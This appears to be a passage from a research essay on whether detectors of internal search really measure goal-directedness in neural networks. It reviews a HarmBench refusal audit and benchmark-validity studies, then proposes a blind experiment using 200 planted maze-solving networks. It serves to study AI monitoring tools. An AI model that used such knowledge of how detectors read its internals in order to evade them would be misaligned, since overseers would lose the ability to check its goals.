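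Low agreement doesn't always mean that a measure is bad. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs of health that need not occur together. Graded goal-directedness may be similar, since it combines how widely, how robustly and how consistently a system pursues an outcome. The high agreement among capability benchmarks may also simply reflect that some models are better at nearly everything, a possibility the study did not rule out.

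In a narrower audit, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single property explains 81 models' results on HarmBench, a set of about 400 harmful requests. If one tendency to refuse explained the results, a statistical model with one number for each AI model should predict which requests it would refuse. A version with three numbers, for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, predicted held-out results clearly better. The copyright requests differed most from the others, probably because reproducing a text depends on having memorized it. But two numbers still predicted results better than one after the researchers removed the copyright requests.

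Stewart and colleagues adopt Borsboom's definition but test only its first condition, that the property exists. They argue that testing causation was unnecessary, since a score can't measure a single property if there isn't one. Their result is a reason for caution about reporting one number for "search", because Hudson listed ten substeps of search, and a detector might combine several that don't rise and fall together.

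### A graded series of planted systems

Researchers who plant search can examine systems whose inner workings they know in advance, which no benchmark study can do. A team could build a series of networks in which less and less of the planning happens while the network runs, instead of fifty planners and some controls. Mazes would suit a first attempt, because a designer can write both a planner and a good set of rules for them. Each network would receive a picture of the maze and a marker for the object it should reach.

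| Step | How the network picks a move |
|---|---|
| 1. Full search | Generates complete routes, scores them and takes the best |
| 2. Short search | Compares routes three moves long, using stored estimates of how good each end point is |
| 3. One-move search | Compares only the neighbouring squares, using stored estimates |
| 4. Stored moves | Looks up what the full planner did in the same position |
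| 5. Heuristics | Adds up rules such as "approach the goal if it is in view" and "follow the wall" |

Steps 2 to 4 are forms of distilled search, in which a planner does some or all of the searching beforehand. Neither step 4 nor step 5 searches while it runs, but only step 4 contains a planner's choices. A detector that gives step 4 a higher reading than step 5 is therefore responding to traces of past planning.

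The team would have to write steps 4 and 5 into the networks directly. If it trained a network to imitate the planner instead, it could not be sure what the network had learned, since the network might pick up some look-ahead, as Leela's seems to have done. Such networks belong in the experiment, but as a separate group whose label is unknown.

The team could match the systems' behaviour by running all five on 1,000 mazes and keeping only those, perhaps 400, in which they make exactly the same moves. On these mazes, the five systems score the same on every behavioural measure, so any difference in a detector's readings must come from how the networks compute their moves.

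Next the team would vary goal pursuit separately from search. It would prepare changes of goal that none of the networks had encountered, such as a familiar object in a new place or a marker that stands for a different object. At each of the five steps, it would build networks that handle about 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of these changes. It could weaken a planner by making it misread some markers, and strengthen a set of heuristics by adding rules. Ten networks of each kind would make 200 in total (5 × 4 × 10). Search and goal pursuit would then be uncorrelated across the set, so the team could see which one a detector's readings track.

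The team should freeze the networks' weights and give no reward while testing the goal changes, because a network that could learn during the test might reach the new goal by trial and error. Friedel and colleagues stopped delivering the drinks for the same reason. Instead of using the marker, the team could give a language model a new belief about what earns reward, as Højmark and colleagues did.

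### Scoring the detectors blind

The people who run the detectors should not know which network is which, and they should fix their thresholds before they see any results. All 200 networks should have the same size and layout, with idle parts added where necessary, because otherwise a detector could tell them apart by shape alone. The team should plant each step by more than one method and reserve one method for the final test, because Szablewski and colleagues found that the way researchers plant a trait can strongly affect how easy it is to read.

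The calibration set should also leave out one form of search, such as a procedure that keeps a single route and repeatedly improves it, so that the detector can be tested on it. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only for known risks that their makers had specified in advance. A detector tested only on the forms of search it was calibrated on would have the same weakness.

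It is useful to compare a detector with a trivial one that always gives the same answer. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a program labeling every record "unsafe" would get 0.69 on the main score of one safety benchmark, beating five of the 21 real models they tested. That score, called F1, doesn't count correct "safe" answers. In the maze experiment, 120 of the 200 networks search at least one move ahead, so a detector that always answered "search" would get an F1 of 0.75.

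The same audit shows why 200 networks is a reasonable number. The correlation between two of the safety benchmarks was −0.64 across seven models but 0.02 across 18. If a team tested 100 independent networks and found a correlation of 0.40, the true value would probably lie between about 0.22 and 0.55, which is enough to rule out 0.70. Copies of one network with small changes don't count as independent, so the team would need to build or train most of the networks separately.

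### Which results would count for which answer

The planted networks can show what a detector responds to, but they can't show how often search and goal pursuit occur together, because the team decided that when it built them. For that, the team has to run the same measures on networks that somebody trained in the ordinary way, on many different tasks and with different architectures. The two sets of results together would distinguish four cases:

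| Detector readings in planted networks | Detector and held-out goal changes in trained networks | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Follow goal pursuit, whatever the amount of search | Agree closely | The detector measures graded goal-directedness, even if its makers meant it to find search |
| Follow search, whatever the goal pursuit | Agree closely | The detector measures search, which can stand in for goal pursuit in networks trained like these |
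| Follow search, whatever the goal pursuit | Agree weakly | The detector measures a narrower property |
| Follow the planting method or general competence | Any result | The detector measures neither |

The team should decide beforehand what "closely" means, for example a noise-corrected correlation whose whole margin of error lies above 0.9. It should also require the detector to agree with held-out goal pursuit as well as it agrees with the second measure of search, since the earlier table lists this as the expected result if there is only one construct. It should then repeat the comparison among networks of similar competence, in case ability explains the agreement, as memory partly did for Sjoerds and colleagues' volunteers.

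Even if the two measures correlate above 0.9, a few networks could cope with nearly every change of goal and still get a low detector reading. The team should examine each of these networks. If disabling a path-extending mechanism or something similar stops a network from reaching new goals, the detector probably missed a form of search. If the team instead finds a set of rules that accounts for the network's moves, and changing a rule changes the moves as expected, the network pursues its goal without search.

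That last check takes a lot of work for each network, as Taufeeque and colleagues' inspection of the Sokoban network did. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for a large language model, so a team would have to rely on whether its two measures of search agree. If they don't, the team can't fill in the second column of the table for those models.
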